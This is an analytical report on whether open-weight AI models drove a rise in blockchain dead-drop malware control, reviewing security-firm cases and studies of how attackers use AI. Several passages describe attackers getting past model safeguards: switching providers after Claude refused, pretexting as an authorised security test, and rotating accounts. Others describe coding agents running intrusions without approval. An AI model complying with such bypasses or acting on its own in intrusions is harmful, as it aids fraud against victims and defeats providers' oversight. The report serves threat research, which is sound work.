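State-backed groups' share of new activity rose from almost nothing to a majority. According to 채, Chainalysis argues that capable AI tools reduced the expertise needed to build command-and-control infrastructure, but if that were the main cause of the surge, newcomers should account for much of the growth. UNC5342 had the technique working by February 2025, months before the models in question appeared, and was soon updating its contract often. North Korea's hackers also had plenty of expertise. DomainTools' *DPRK Malware Modularity* (2026) describes a mature programme in which separate teams develop malware in parallel for espionage, theft and disruption.

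The group's code has improved with practice. Smart and Sovershennyi describe the disguise on its first payload as much simpler than later versions, almost a prototype. More recently, Trend Micro found that the group had hidden the workings of its InvisibleFerret malware with Cython, a conventional programming tool that translates Python code into C or C++ and compiles it. A competent programmer could have made either change without an AI model, though one could have helped.

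Criminals also needed less skill because they could already pay for services run by others. Magee and colleagues think UNC5142 may have been distributing malware on behalf of other criminals, and note that such services give customers of "varying levels of technical sophistication" access to victims' systems. If they are right, an attacker who could not write a smart contract could pay someone who had written one well before mid-2025. The Polygon rental service offers much the same. A rise in low-skilled users might therefore come from a growing rental market, from AI, or from rental operators who use AI to serve more customers.

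AI could still have played a large role, because skilled groups can use it too. Claims Journal reports that Chainalysis thinks open models let hackers work on a larger scale, while state groups make the attacks more sophisticated. UNC5342 needs a steady supply of recruiter profiles, company websites, coding exercises and newly disguised versions of its malware. Its members could produce all of these without AI, but a model might let the same number of people run several times as many fake interviews. More campaigns would probably mean replacing more servers, and therefore writing to the blockchains more often.

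The scale argument fits a state-led rise much better than the skill argument does, but it is harder to test. If AI mainly brought in beginners, the blockchain records should show many new operators, each making a few writes. If it mainly helped experienced teams, the same operators should be writing more often and running more campaigns at once. But a team that hired more staff, or used the method more because it had worked, would leave the same pattern.

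## What the reports say AI did, and what the timing shows

Chainalysis links the surge to open AI models by comparing its timing with the models' release dates. Attackers made few writes to blockchains before the models came out and many afterwards. Blockchain records don't show which model, if any, an attacker used, so the link is inferred from timing alone.

### Four claims about AI

News coverage of the finding conflates four claims about AI that need different evidence. The narrowest is that the models will write malicious code on request, which Chainalysis asserts in the summary of its report. Researchers can test this by asking the models for such code, and it could be true even if no attacker had ever used the models.

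Several reports make the broader claim that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. 채 attributes this view to Chainalysis, and Bloomberg's story in Claims Journal opens by saying that open-source AI is "making it easier" to hide malicious code on blockchains. TRM Labs puts it most strongly, writing in its account of AI and cryptocurrency crime that the "skill floor collapsed" because no-code malware kits and uncensored language models let anyone run a scheme. But a no-code kit is a ready-made package that need not involve AI, so TRM Labs is attributing the change to two separate causes.

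Chainalysis also says that AI lets attackers work on a larger scale. It had made a similar argument about theft from smart contracts, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*. The firm described attackers who use chains of AI models to scan thousands of contracts whose source code is not public, then pick out the ones most worth robbing. Analysing one contract once took a skilled person days, so partly automating the work removes a bottleneck. Storing a server address in a contract, as dead drops do, was never that difficult, so evidence about scanning has little bearing on dead drops.

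The strongest claim is that AI caused the rise. This is true only if attackers used the models and made more writes as a result. An attacker could use a model every day to compose emails and still run the same number of campaigns.

### "Since", "fuels" and "pushed"

Chainalysis wrote that dead drops had surged 440% "since the launch of" the Chinese models. Taken literally, the phrase only gives a starting date, but readers will readily believe that a powerful new technology explains what came after it. It would be about as accurate to write that dead drops had surged since July 2025, when UNC5142, the fake-update gang, made its last known write, and few readers would take that as an explanation.

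The Claims Journal headline that AI "fuels" the surge treats a match in timing as a cause. Bloomberg's story credits Chainalysis with the causal claim that the new models "are allowing hackers to carry out attacks on a larger scale". That claim is weaker than the headline, because a model could allow larger attacks without accounting for a 440% rise.

Udinmwen's article for TechRadar made the strongest claim about AI. Its alternative headline attributed the whole increase to AI, stating that "unrestricted AI models have pushed these attacks up 440%". The main headline did not mention AI, and the social media version said only that AI "is helping" hackers. Uko's headline for Tom's Hardware eight days later was more careful, saying that state actors were driving the surge and that open-weight language models were "linked to" it. BlockchainReporter made a less obvious change by measuring the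 rise from when attackers began using the models to produce malware, rather than from the launch, as Chainalysis had. Nobody has established when attackers began using the models, or whether they did.

Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, was more cautious than the headlines that credited AI. He told Cointelegraph that the firm had found a "clear point-in-time association" but could not prove that the attackers had used the models. A report on 20 September, the day before TechRadar published, gave a related caveat that the firm's method cannot single out one model or establish that AI alone caused the surge. Jardine's caveat goes further because it leaves open whether the models played any part, whereas saying that AI was not the only cause still suggests that it was one of them.

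### The models of July 2025

The summary of Chainalysis's report describes the models without naming any. Three large Chinese open-weight models fit the description and the date.

| Model | Developer | Release date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 11 July 2025 | 1 trillion |
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | 22 July 2025 | 480 billion |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | 28 July 2025 | 355 billion |

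All three developers promoted their models for programming and for "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a long task by operating other software. An attacker who wanted help with malware would have had good reason to try them.

The July models were not the first capable open models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and UNC5342 stored its first malicious payload on a blockchain 18 days later. No evidence connects the two events, and Chinese companies were releasing strong models every few months, so almost any change in hackers' behaviour would have come soon after a release. The report on the first half of 2025 from SlowMist, a blockchain security company, already had a section on "Unrestricted Large Language Models" as a threat. Criminals already had models to use before July, although the July models may have been better.

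American companies were releasing open models too. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Even if open models caused a rise from that month on, the dates cannot show that the Chinese ones were responsible.

The size of the July models also makes them harder for attackers to run in private. Kimi K2 takes up about a terabyte when stored at one byte per parameter, and running it at a useful speed requires a server with several specialised chips. A state-backed group could buy or rent such a server, but a small criminal crew would more likely pay a hosting company for access to the model, and that company might keep logs and close accounts. Smaller models avoid this problem but are less capable. For example, the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder that Alibaba released at the end of July can run on a powerful personal computer.

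### What a before-and-after comparison needs

An interrupted time series is a standard method for estimating the effect of an event that researchers could not run as an experiment, such as a new law or a price change. Researchers take regular measurements from before and after the event, extend the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without it, and compare that estimate with what did happen. The method can give good evidence of cause, but it needs a precise date for the event, a reliable earlier trend and no other important change at the same time. Adding a comparison group that the event did not affect makes the evidence much stronger.

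A model has a precise launch date, but it can't affect attacks until attackers use it. Some attackers might have tried Kimi K2 within days, while others might have taken months or never tried it. An effect could therefore appear at almost any time after July 2025, which makes the AI explanation hard to refute.

The earlier trend matters even more, because steady growth of about 15% a month would have produced the whole 5.4-fold rise without any new cause in July.

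The published averages cannot rule that out. A basic version of the method estimates the level and slope before the event and the change in each afterwards. Estimating those four quantities takes more than two averages, but weekly counts would be enough. A typical week would have had about 14 writes at the early rate, give or take four if each write were independent, and about 78 at the later rate, so a sudden jump would stand out within a week or two. Analysts could then see whether it came before or after Kimi K2, and whether one operator had produced it.

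A comparison group is hard to find because the models became available almost everywhere at once. The most useful comparison may be with dead drops that do not use blockchains, such as instructions hidden in YouTube or Pastebin posts. An AI model that helps an attacker write malware should help whether the malware reads its instructions from a blockchain or from a post. If both kinds of dead drop had risen fivefold, a general cause such as AI would look likely, but a rise in only the blockchain kind would more likely be due to something particular to blockchains.

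Nobody has published that comparison, but some broader counts allow a rough estimate. CrowdStrike found that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year, as Palmer (2026) reported in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*. The TRM Labs count of cryptocurrency hacks rose about 2.5-fold, while malicious writes rose 5.4-fold. Even if AI caused the whole rise in hacks and had the same effect on dead drops, a further increase of about 2.2-fold would be unexplained. The units differ, and AI might help more with dead drops than with other attacks, but the gap suggests that something besides a general AI-driven rise in cybercrime contributed.

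### The case for the AI explanation

The technique was cheap and well documented long before 2025, yet attackers were making only about two writes a day. The obstacle may have been labour, because a dead drop is useful only as part of a larger operation that needs lures, malware, servers and constant changes to avoid detection. Models that are good at programming reduce this work, and Chainalysis measures the rise from the month in which three such models came out.

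States accounted for most of the growth, but the reported shares imply that criminal writes rose too, by at least 80%. A decision by North Korea's hackers to use blockchains more often would not explain the criminal increase. AI models might explain both increases, because they became available to everyone at the same time.

Groups linked to North Korea and Iran account for about two-thirds of the new activity, which is consistent with a role for open models in particular. The leading American providers do not offer their hosted models in either country, and open models should make the most difference to people who have trouble getting the alternatives. However, hackers can disguise their location, as North Korea's fake recruiters routinely do, which weakens the argument.

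Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating mundane tasks to AI and using it to develop advanced malware. This is another before-and-after comparison with some of the same weaknesses, since a group that adopts AI may also be expanding in other ways. But it starts from when the groups began using AI, which is a better starting point than the launch of a model. The groups were experienced state hackers who used AI to do more, which closely parallels what Chainalysis suggests happened with dead drops.

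Attackers can run open models privately, so the blockchain records might look the same even if those models had caused the entire surge. This limits what we can conclude from the lack of direct evidence.

However, faster work does not necessarily produce successful attacks. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Unit 42 researchers examined 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12, or 3%, had reached devices in real use. If the same pattern holds for dead drops, AI may have raised the number of writes much more than the number of victims. Attackers who build and test more malware may post more payloads, including some that no infected device ever reads, but they have little reason to keep updating those payloads unless they have infected machines to control.

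### What else changed in 2025

The best-supported rival explanation is that state groups expanded their use of a method they had already adopted. UNC5342 began using blockchains in February 2025, and most of its pointer activity began in early June, about a month before Moonshot released Kimi K2. Models released in July cannot have started that activity. They could have helped the group grow later, but a group can also expand its use of an effective method without new technology.

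North Korea's hackers also gained skill, focus and funding over a decade, according to *Nation-state hackers deliver malware from “bulletproof” blockchains*. The article cites the analytics firm Elliptic's estimate that the country had stolen more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 by early October. It also reports that UNC5342 could move a payload from Ethereum to BNB Smart Chain with one transaction, which made analysis harder and reduced fees. Each such move adds at least one write to the count, even if the group infects nobody new.

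This explanation and the AI explanation could both be true, since state groups could have made most of the additional writes and AI could have enabled them to. To separate AI's effect from the groups' own growth, an analyst would need to know whether the groups were growing as fast before they adopted AI, or whether similar groups without AI grew as fast.

Pressure from defenders could have had a similar effect. Raghuprasad explains the move to blockchains as a response to takedowns, and attackers who lose servers more often have to update their instructions more often.

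Publicity may have brought in imitators. Google published its two studies of the technique in October 2025, and news outlets reported them widely. Google wrote the studies for defenders, but criminals could also learn from them that a state-backed group trusted the method, and anyone could copy the contracts from public blockchains. This could explain growth among criminals in late 2025 and 2026. If weekly counts showed the rise beginning in July or August 2025, publicity could have added to it but not started it.

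Hosted coding agents are the alternative explanation that is hardest to separate from open models, because both spread in the same months and help with the same work. A coding agent writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. OpenAI introduced its Codex agent on 16 May 2025, Anthropic made Claude Code generally available on 22 May, and Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June. If attackers used these products instead of open models, AI contributed to the surge but the releases of open models did not.

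There is evidence that criminals use hosted models even when they appear to be using something else. Google examined Xanthorox, an AI service that its sellers advertised to criminals as an independent model, and found that it relied on commercial hosted models, with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Rapid7, a security company, recovered files from a phishing operation whose operator had used AI coding assistants throughout and switched providers when one model began refusing requests. Neither case involved a blockchain dead drop, but in both, attackers kept using hosted models despite safeguards and account closures.

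Better detection could also account for part of the rise. Chainalysis first estimated that illicit addresses received $24.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2023. A year later, in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, it raised that estimate to $46.1 billion, largely because it had identified more addresses. Later discoveries could likewise raise or lower the 440% figure.

Defenders' use of AI may also explain part of the surge, if it helped analysts find more writes in 2026. TRM Labs says AI has scaled up the response to crime roughly as much as it has scaled up crime, and Chainalysis sells AI agents for blockchain investigations.

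### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different patterns, and the dates on the public record could test several of them.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Open models released in July 2025 | A rise after 11 July across many unrelated campaigns | Daily counts by campaign, and traces of open models on attackers' computers |
| State groups expanding | A rise that begins before July, mostly from established operators | Daily counts for each operator, and the sources of money for new wallets |
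| More takedowns by defenders | Bursts of writes in the days after server shutdowns | Dates of shutdowns matched to dates of writes |
| Publicity and imitation | New operators from October 2025, some with copied contracts | The date of each operator's first write, and comparisons of contract code |
| Hosted coding agents | A rise from May or June 2025 across many campaigns | Providers' logs and attackers' own files |
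| Better detection | A smaller rise when analysts recount using only their earlier methods | The date and method by which analysts found each wallet |

The most useful additional data would be daily counts for each campaign. Chainalysis must already have most of these, since it calculated a daily average and attributed part of the activity to particular groups. With them, analysts could repeat the before-and-after comparison using false starting dates, such as January or April 2025. If those dates produced increases nearly as large, analysts would have little reason to treat July as a turning point.

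On current evidence, expansion by state groups explains more of the rise than any other single factor, because it fits both the attribution figures and the activity that began before July. AI could have sped up that expansion, and publicity and rented malware could account for much of the criminal growth. The timing justifies investigating the July models but is weak evidence that they caused the surge.

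Even perfect daily counts could not separate the effect of Claude Code from that of Kimi K2. Claude Code became generally available only seven weeks before Kimi K2 came out, and attackers could easily take longer than that to adopt either, so a rise in August 2025 would fit both. Only evidence from the attackers' side, such as saved prompts, software settings or a provider's account records, can show which model they used.

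## Attackers whose own files showed how they used AI

The best evidence of how attackers use AI is on their own computers. Coding agents save transcripts of their sessions, command histories list the programs someone ran, and settings files record which model the agent uses and the address where the agent connects to it. Investigators seldom see these files, but in 2026 security companies published three cases in which they did, because each operator had left a server folder open to anyone with a web browser.

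### What finished malware can reveal

Finished malware may hold few signs of AI help, even when attackers don't scramble their code. Many kinds of malware are compiled into machine instructions, which removes most of the comments, names and formatting in the source code.

*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) describes a classifier that could accurately tell which of several known AI models had written a C program from its source code. Malware analysts have a harder task because they often have only the compiled program, they don't know which models to consider, and a person may have rewritten much of the model's output. A detector may also fail if attackers switch to a model outside its training data. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026), a study of machine-written code, notes this weakness in detectors of AI-written prose.

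AI use is easier to detect when malware contacts a model while running. *FragBench* (2026) includes a catalogue of cyber incidents that distinguishes directly observed AI use from use that a security vendor inferred. The observed cases include APT28's PROMPTSTEAL malware, which queried Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model through the hosting site Hugging Face during an attack. The catalogue lists AI-assisted malware development by the North Korean group Coral Sleet only as likely, because Microsoft inferred it. A blockchain dead drop doesn't need a model to work, so any AI help would have come while the attacker was writing the code.

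### A blockchain control system that never went live

One of the exposed operators was building a blockchain dead drop. Panwar, who analysed the operator's files for the security company CloudSEK, describes a Chinese-speaking criminal who was active from 10 to 28 July 2026 and mainly targeted cryptocurrency businesses. CloudSEK catalogued and copied 142,262 files, including transcripts of AI sessions, command histories and stolen data.

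The operator ran four coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and the open-source Hermes and pi. The operator sent them tasks over the messaging service Telegram, and they carried out intrusions without stopping for approval. The files contained 12,048 records of administrator accounts that the operator had planted on 8,996 WordPress sites. The files also held private keys or recovery phrases for hundreds of cryptocurrency wallets, most of which came from the unprotected database of a rival criminal's phishing sites.

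Panwar counted a target as breached only if the files contained data taken from it, and ignored the operator's claims of success. About 34 entries passed this test. Other efforts failed, such as when the operator checked 6,326 targets for one software flaw and broke into none of them. Panwar concludes that the agents let one person do far more than they could have done by hand. That is probably true, but criminals used ordinary scripts to break into WordPress sites in bulk long before coding agents existed, so the 12,048 records don't measure what AI added.

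The blockchain project, called DeadDropC2, dates from the last four days of activity. It had a smart contract to hold encrypted commands, a program to write them and malware to read them. The operator described the design in a Chinese-language research paper. If the operator had used it on a main network, it would have produced the kind of writes that Chainalysis counts.

The operator never used the system live. The only run that Panwar found was a test on a blockchain simulated in the computer's memory. The settings file needed for live use did not exist, and the command history showed no use of the program for sending commands. The project's two wallets had no money and no transactions on the main network. The wallet check did not cover the public test network that the malware was set up to read, but the other evidence suggests that the operator wrote nothing there either.

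The malware was also unfinished. It could check in, wait or shut down, but its commands to run programs, download files, update itself and steal data only made entries in a log. DeadDropC2 therefore added nothing to the 440% rise and, like ChainDrop, probably came too late to contribute.

It is unclear whether AI wrote the code. The operator used agents for much of the work, so at least one probably helped with this project. But Panwar ties the recovered prompts to intrusions and does not attribute the contract or the malware to a model. A model may have left the commands unfinished because it would write only a harmless simulation, or a programmer may have meant to complete them later. A transcript of an agent writing the contract would settle the question.

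### Where the operator's GLM model ran

Claude Code and Codex run on the user's computer and send requests to a model elsewhere, and a user can set them up to use another company's model. According to Panwar, the operator sent all the agents' requests through a private proxy, a relay on a second server, to a GLM model from Z.ai. Panwar says this cut costs and hid the activity from the major providers. Finding Claude Code on an attacker's machine therefore doesn't prove that the attacker used Anthropic's model.

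The proxy labeled the model "zai-glm5.2". GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, and the research firm SemiAnalysis dates the release of its weights to 16 June 2026, 24 days before the operator's first recorded activity. Z.ai also sold online access to the model, so the operator could have used either the downloaded weights or Z.ai's service. Panwar calls the proxy self-hosted, but a self-hosted proxy can send requests to a model on someone else's server.

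The software on the second server suggests that the model ran on an online service. Panwar names two programs, LiteLLM and llmio, which pass requests to models but don't run them. LiteLLM's developer page *Z.AI (Zhipu AI)* shows how to connect to GLM with a key for Z.ai's service. The software directory Ecosyste.ms lists llmio as a gateway that balances requests between model services. However, programs like these can also forward requests to a model on the user's own hardware.

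The operator most likely used GLM-5.2 through an online service, which would probably have cost less than running it privately, though the published evidence doesn't prove it. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives the model's size as 753 billion parameters, about three-quarters that of Kimi K2, so running it privately would also take a powerful server. Panwar does not describe any hardware capable of running it. The news site ProPakistani reports that Z.ai's cheapest subscription for coding agents costs the equivalent of $12.60 a month and works with Claude Code.

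The answer affects how much the open release of the weights mattered.

| Where GLM may have run | Who could have monitored the requests | Whether the operator needed the weights to be open |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own hardware | Only the operator | Yes |
| Z.ai's online service | Z.ai | No |
| Another company's online service | That company | Probably, because the company would need a copy of the weights |

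If the operator used Z.ai's service, then a Chinese open-weight model helped a criminal, but it could have done so even if Z.ai had never published the weights.

### VoidLink's 88,000 lines

VoidLink is a set of malware tools for breaking into Linux computers, especially cloud servers, and hiding there. Check Point Research, part of a security company, first described it on 13 January 2026 and thought that a coordinated team had spent months on it. A week later, Check Point Research reported in *VoidLink* (2026) that the developer was probably one person, who had directed an AI agent to write almost all of the malware.

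The developer used TRAE SOLO, the paid version of ByteDance's coding tool TRAE. TRAE automatically saves files that preserve parts of the user's instructions, and the developer apparently copied these to an exposed server along with the malware. The files included a work plan for three teams of programmers, none of which seems to have existed. The AI had written the plan, then followed it one stage at a time while the developer checked and corrected the results. The earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025. A test report from 4 December described a working program of more than 88,000 lines, so the AI had averaged over 12,000 lines a day.

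Check Point Research tested this account by giving the recovered plans to the standard version of TRAE. The model began producing code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. The test shows that the method works, but the researchers started with detailed specifications, and writing those is a large part of building any complicated program.

The developer had earlier work to draw on. The recovered instructions refer to an existing design and a small body of code. Cisco Talos found victims of VoidLink going back to September 2025, two months before the earliest plan, and believes they had an earlier version. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* examined a separate collection of the project's files and found at least four generations of the component that conceals the malware. Someone had made ten successive attempts at the part of it that hides network connections from a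 common Linux tool. The under-a-week figure therefore describes a rebuild. That is still very fast, although line counts can make AI tools look more productive than they are, because the tools often write more code than a task needs.

VoidLink is also a rare test of whether analysts can detect AI use in finished malware, because one team assessed it before the developer's files became public. On 16 January, four days before Check Point Research revealed AI's role, Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%. The analysts noticed that error messages had the same format, unrelated parts carried the same version number, and sample data used the name "John Doe". They concluded that a skilled developer had supplied the design and used AI to work faster.

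That was a good judgement, and it qualifies the claim in Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) that AI's involvement was invisible until the developer's mistake exposed it. But VoidLink was unusually easy to read. One version contained about 700 kilobytes of its own source code, including the developer's comments. In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing found numbered phases in the finished program, with phase 7 missing and phase 5 used twice. He says professional malware developers normally remove such traces. He also had an advantage over Sysdig because AI's role was already public when he did his analysis. Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code* dates it to 9 February.

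None of these analysts identified the model that wrote the code. Even Check Point Research, which had the developer's files, names the coding tool but not the model behind it. VoidLink therefore shows what AI can do for a malware developer, but not whether that AI was an open-weight model. The version Downing studied contacted an ordinary server whose address was written into the program, so it would not have contributed to the blockchain count.

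VoidLink may not have been a criminal project. It records what its users do and gives them different levels of access, as a company with legal obligations might want. Cisco Talos could not rule out that the intrusions it saw were part of an authorised security exercise. The people carrying out the intrusions did not appear to use AI tools, though AI had helped build their malware.

### A change of model in Operation ASTERIX

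Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) describes a more ordinary case, the phishing operation mentioned earlier for its change of AI providers. Its operator tried to steal cryptocurrency by telephone and email. The operator's server held about 885,000 phone numbers. The operator checked 316,002 German numbers against the exchange Crypto.com and found 43,066 with accounts. Callers could then pose as support staff and persuade the account owners to install a fake wallet program, which asked for the phrase that unlocks their money.

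The operator used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to build the websites' software, and Claude Code to write scripts and process data. For example, Claude Code tidied a list of more than 100,000 Polish phone numbers. Much of this was routine office work that would look harmless out of context.

Claude refused to help the operator disguise a fake version of the wallet program Ledger Live. The operator then gave the job to Kimi K2.7 Code, a later model in the Kimi K2 series from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi also resisted parts of the work, and Rapid7 could not establish whether it eventually complied. Rapid7 lists an installer from Kimi's website among the AI tools in the case, which suggests that the operator used Moonshot's online service.

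Some of the AI-assisted malware did not fully work. The Windows version of the fake Trezor wallet had a faulty settings file, so it could not restart itself or replace the real program as the macOS version did, though it could still collect recovery phrases that victims typed in. Rapid7 does not say whether a person or a model made the mistake. It found no new techniques in the operation, and one of the phishing systems had sent only six emails in about two weeks. The stolen phrases went to the operator through Telegram, not a blockchain.

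### What the cases suggest about skill, speed and choice of model

The researchers disagree about how much skill VoidLink required. Downing thinks the code was written with little human supervision and concludes that AI has lowered the barrier to making advanced malware. Sysdig and Check Point Research describe a capable developer who worked much faster with AI. The repeated attempts Elastic Security Labs found support the second view, because the developer had to recognise that earlier versions were unreliable and keep asking for better ones. The traces Downing found show careless cleaning up by a developer who could still have been an expert in other areas.

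The operator CloudSEK described also knew how to find weaknesses in other people's systems, but left a whole working folder open to the internet. The ASTERIX operator may have depended more on AI for basic programming, but already had a fraud operation in which to use the software. The evidence doesn't show AI turning a complete beginner into a capable attacker in any of the three cases, so they support Chainalysis's argument about scale more than its argument about skill.

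Only VoidLink offers a good measure of development speed. DeadDropC2 appeared within four days, but a competent programmer could write a simple dead drop in that time without AI. None of the recovered files shows that faster development led an attacker to run more campaigns or write to a blockchain more often.

The operators seem to have chosen models that were cheap, convenient and likely to comply with their requests. All three appear to have tried to bypass their models' safeguards, with varying or unknown success. No published evidence confirms that any of them ran a model privately, which only open weights allow. This agrees with Check Point Research's finding that criminals on underground forums still get more from commercial models.

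### Why exposed attackers may be unusual

Researchers learned how these operators used AI because the operators made mistakes, so the cases probably overrepresent careless people. Check Point Research says more capable AI users leave far fewer traces on open forums, and asks how many other advanced tools came from developers who used AI but whose files never leaked. Skilled attackers might use AI more heavily than these three, or less because they need less help.

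Attackers who use AI heavily may also be more likely to be discovered this way, because coding agents produce plans, transcripts and logs that give investigators more to find. An agent can even cause the leak. Unit 42 recovered files from an operator who ran the Chinese model DeepSeek through Hermes, one of the programs used by the operator CloudSEK described. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the agent had exposed the operation by starting a file server in its home folder. Security companies also have more reason to publish such cases, since a folder of ordinary hacking scripts would attract less attention.

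More similar cases do not remove this bias. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes a campaign whose targets included the archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party. In July, Hunt.io had reported on a separate operator who used Claude Code and DeepSeek. These cases show that several attackers work this way, but researchers cannot calculate what share of all attackers do, because they don't know how many others kept their files private.

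The gap is widest for the groups behind most of the blockchain activity. CloudSEK, Check Point Research and Rapid7 do not link the operators they describe to North Korea or Iran.

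## Which AI models attackers use in larger samples

Security companies and AI developers have also studied larger samples of attackers, using criminal forums, banned accounts and collections of malware. They find that attackers use hosted models far more than open-weight models they run themselves. But use of these self-run models is much harder to detect, so the true difference may be smaller.

### Criminals who tried running their own models

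Check Point Research follows underground criminal forums. Its digest for January and February 2026 describes people at every skill level exploring open-weight models they could run themselves, mainly to avoid refusals, account bans and logging. The results disappointed them, and even people with openly malicious aims got more done with commercial models. Forum members estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, depending on the performance they wanted, and the training time at 3 to 12 months. One seller of command-and-control systems and other attack tools concluded that a local model was "more of a burden than something productive".

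Some of the disappointment probably came from the criminals' choice of models. Two that Check Point Research names, WizardLM 33B and OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral, date from 2023, and WizardLM 33B has about one-thirtieth as many parameters as Kimi K2. Complaints about such models are poor evidence of how much the July 2025 models could help an attacker. But they suggest that many criminals were experimenting with models small enough to run on ordinary hardware, not with the large Chinese models blamed for the surge.

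Two later reports broadly confirm the finding. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes the same debate on the forums but associates it with less skilled attackers. More advanced attackers used commercial models for most work and open or uncensored models where the commercial ones refused. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) ranks misuse of commercial models as the most common way attackers get access to AI in practice and says self-hosting remains "more aspirational than practical".

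Attackers can also pay for an AI service built for crime, such as WormGPT, but users came to regard these services as technically weak. A breach of WormGPT exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers, so demand for unrestricted AI was evidently still large.

Forums are a biased sample because skilled attackers post there less. North Korea's hackers, for example, can ask colleagues which model to run, so they have little reason to ask on a forum.

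### Open-weight models on someone else's servers

Check Point Research separates commercial services from self-hosted models, but attackers can also use open-weight models through commercial services. The operator CloudSEK described probably used GLM-5.2 this way. Attackers could therefore prefer commercial services, as Check Point Research finds, and still rely heavily on Chinese open-weight models.

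Check Point Research analysed the communications of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group with more than 330 published victims by May 2026. It found that members preferred Chinese services, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, because these had fewer restrictions. They discussed running a local model on stolen data but admitted that they didn't know how. One member also recommended a version of Qwen 3.5 "with all barriers removed". If that description was accurate, someone had probably altered the published weights, and the group could have benefited from the open release without running a model itself.

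EvilTokens, a paid phishing service for criminals, relies more clearly on open models. It uses two Llama models, whose weights the American company Meta published, through the hosting company Groq. The smaller model searches as many as 5,000 stolen emails for account numbers and payment deadlines. The larger one drafts fraudulent payment requests in the victim's style. EvilTokens uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini only to translate stolen emails. Check Point Research thinks the operators divided the work this way to keep the riskiest requests away from OpenAI's closer monitoring.

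In this case, an open-weight model helped criminals avoid a stricter provider. However, Groq could still have monitored the requests, and the operators got past the models' safeguards with a false story about an authorised security test, a trick that people also use on hosted models. The models were also American, so the case supports concern about open weights in general but not the claim about Chinese models.

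### What 832 banned accounts did with Claude

AI providers can see what attackers ask for, which forum posts rarely show in full. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough recorded detail to match against MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, and it leaves out attackers whom Anthropic never noticed.

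Malware development was the most common specific use, found in 560 accounts (67%). About 65% of the accounts used Claude to disguise files or code, and 55% to weaken a victim's defences. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Most of these attackers wanted help with preparation, which is also when a model would be most useful for a blockchain dead drop.

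In the second half of the period, roughly September 2025 to March 2026, Guru and colleagues saw more specialised attackers building command-and-control infrastructure and remote-access malware with Claude. The timing fits the surge in blockchain writes, and no other large sample comes closer to the kind of AI use that Chainalysis suspects. But the study does not link any account to a blockchain dead drop. Claude is also a hosted model, so if these attackers contributed to the surge, they did so without open weights.

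The attackers also appeared to become more dangerous. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The score measures how much concern a case deserves, and because it is a sum, an account can score highly even if no victim is known and no attack succeeded.

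Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. A change in who used Claude could have had the same effect. If 33 of every 100 accounts were at medium risk or above, and 41 of the 67 low-risk users then switched to other models, the share at medium risk or above would rise to 56% without anyone becoming more dangerous. Any users who left may have switched to open-weight models, but Anthropic's records can't show where they went.

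### State-backed hackers who used Gemini

Most of the blockchain activity that Chainalysis attributed came from groups linked to North Korea and Iran, so the models they choose matter more than the ones forum members choose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that hackers working for both governments used Gemini, Google's hosted model, in late 2025. UNC2970, a North Korean group whose members pose as corporate recruiters, used it to research defence and security companies, including their technical jobs and salaries. The Iranian group APT42 used it to write and debug malicious tools. Google's analysts also report that state-sponsored hackers used Gemini for command-and-control development.

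Google does not connect these uses to dead drops, and UNC2970 is a different group from UNC5342. But at least some North Korean and Iranian hackers got access to American models even though the providers don't serve their countries. This weakens the argument that open models matter especially to hackers from those countries.

In the May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that two Chinese-linked groups were using or trying tools that automatically register paid accounts, or that combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection. Such tools let attackers keep their access when a provider closes one account. The groups could have downloaded open-weight models instead, so their effort suggests that they found hosted models better or easier to use, at least for some tasks.

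Google knows most about the misuse of its own model, Gemini. When attackers work outside Google's platform, its analysts have only the finished program to examine. In one case, criminals had built a program to bypass two-factor login checks. The analysts were highly confident that AI had helped, because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity rating. They did not believe the model was Gemini, but they did not identify another.

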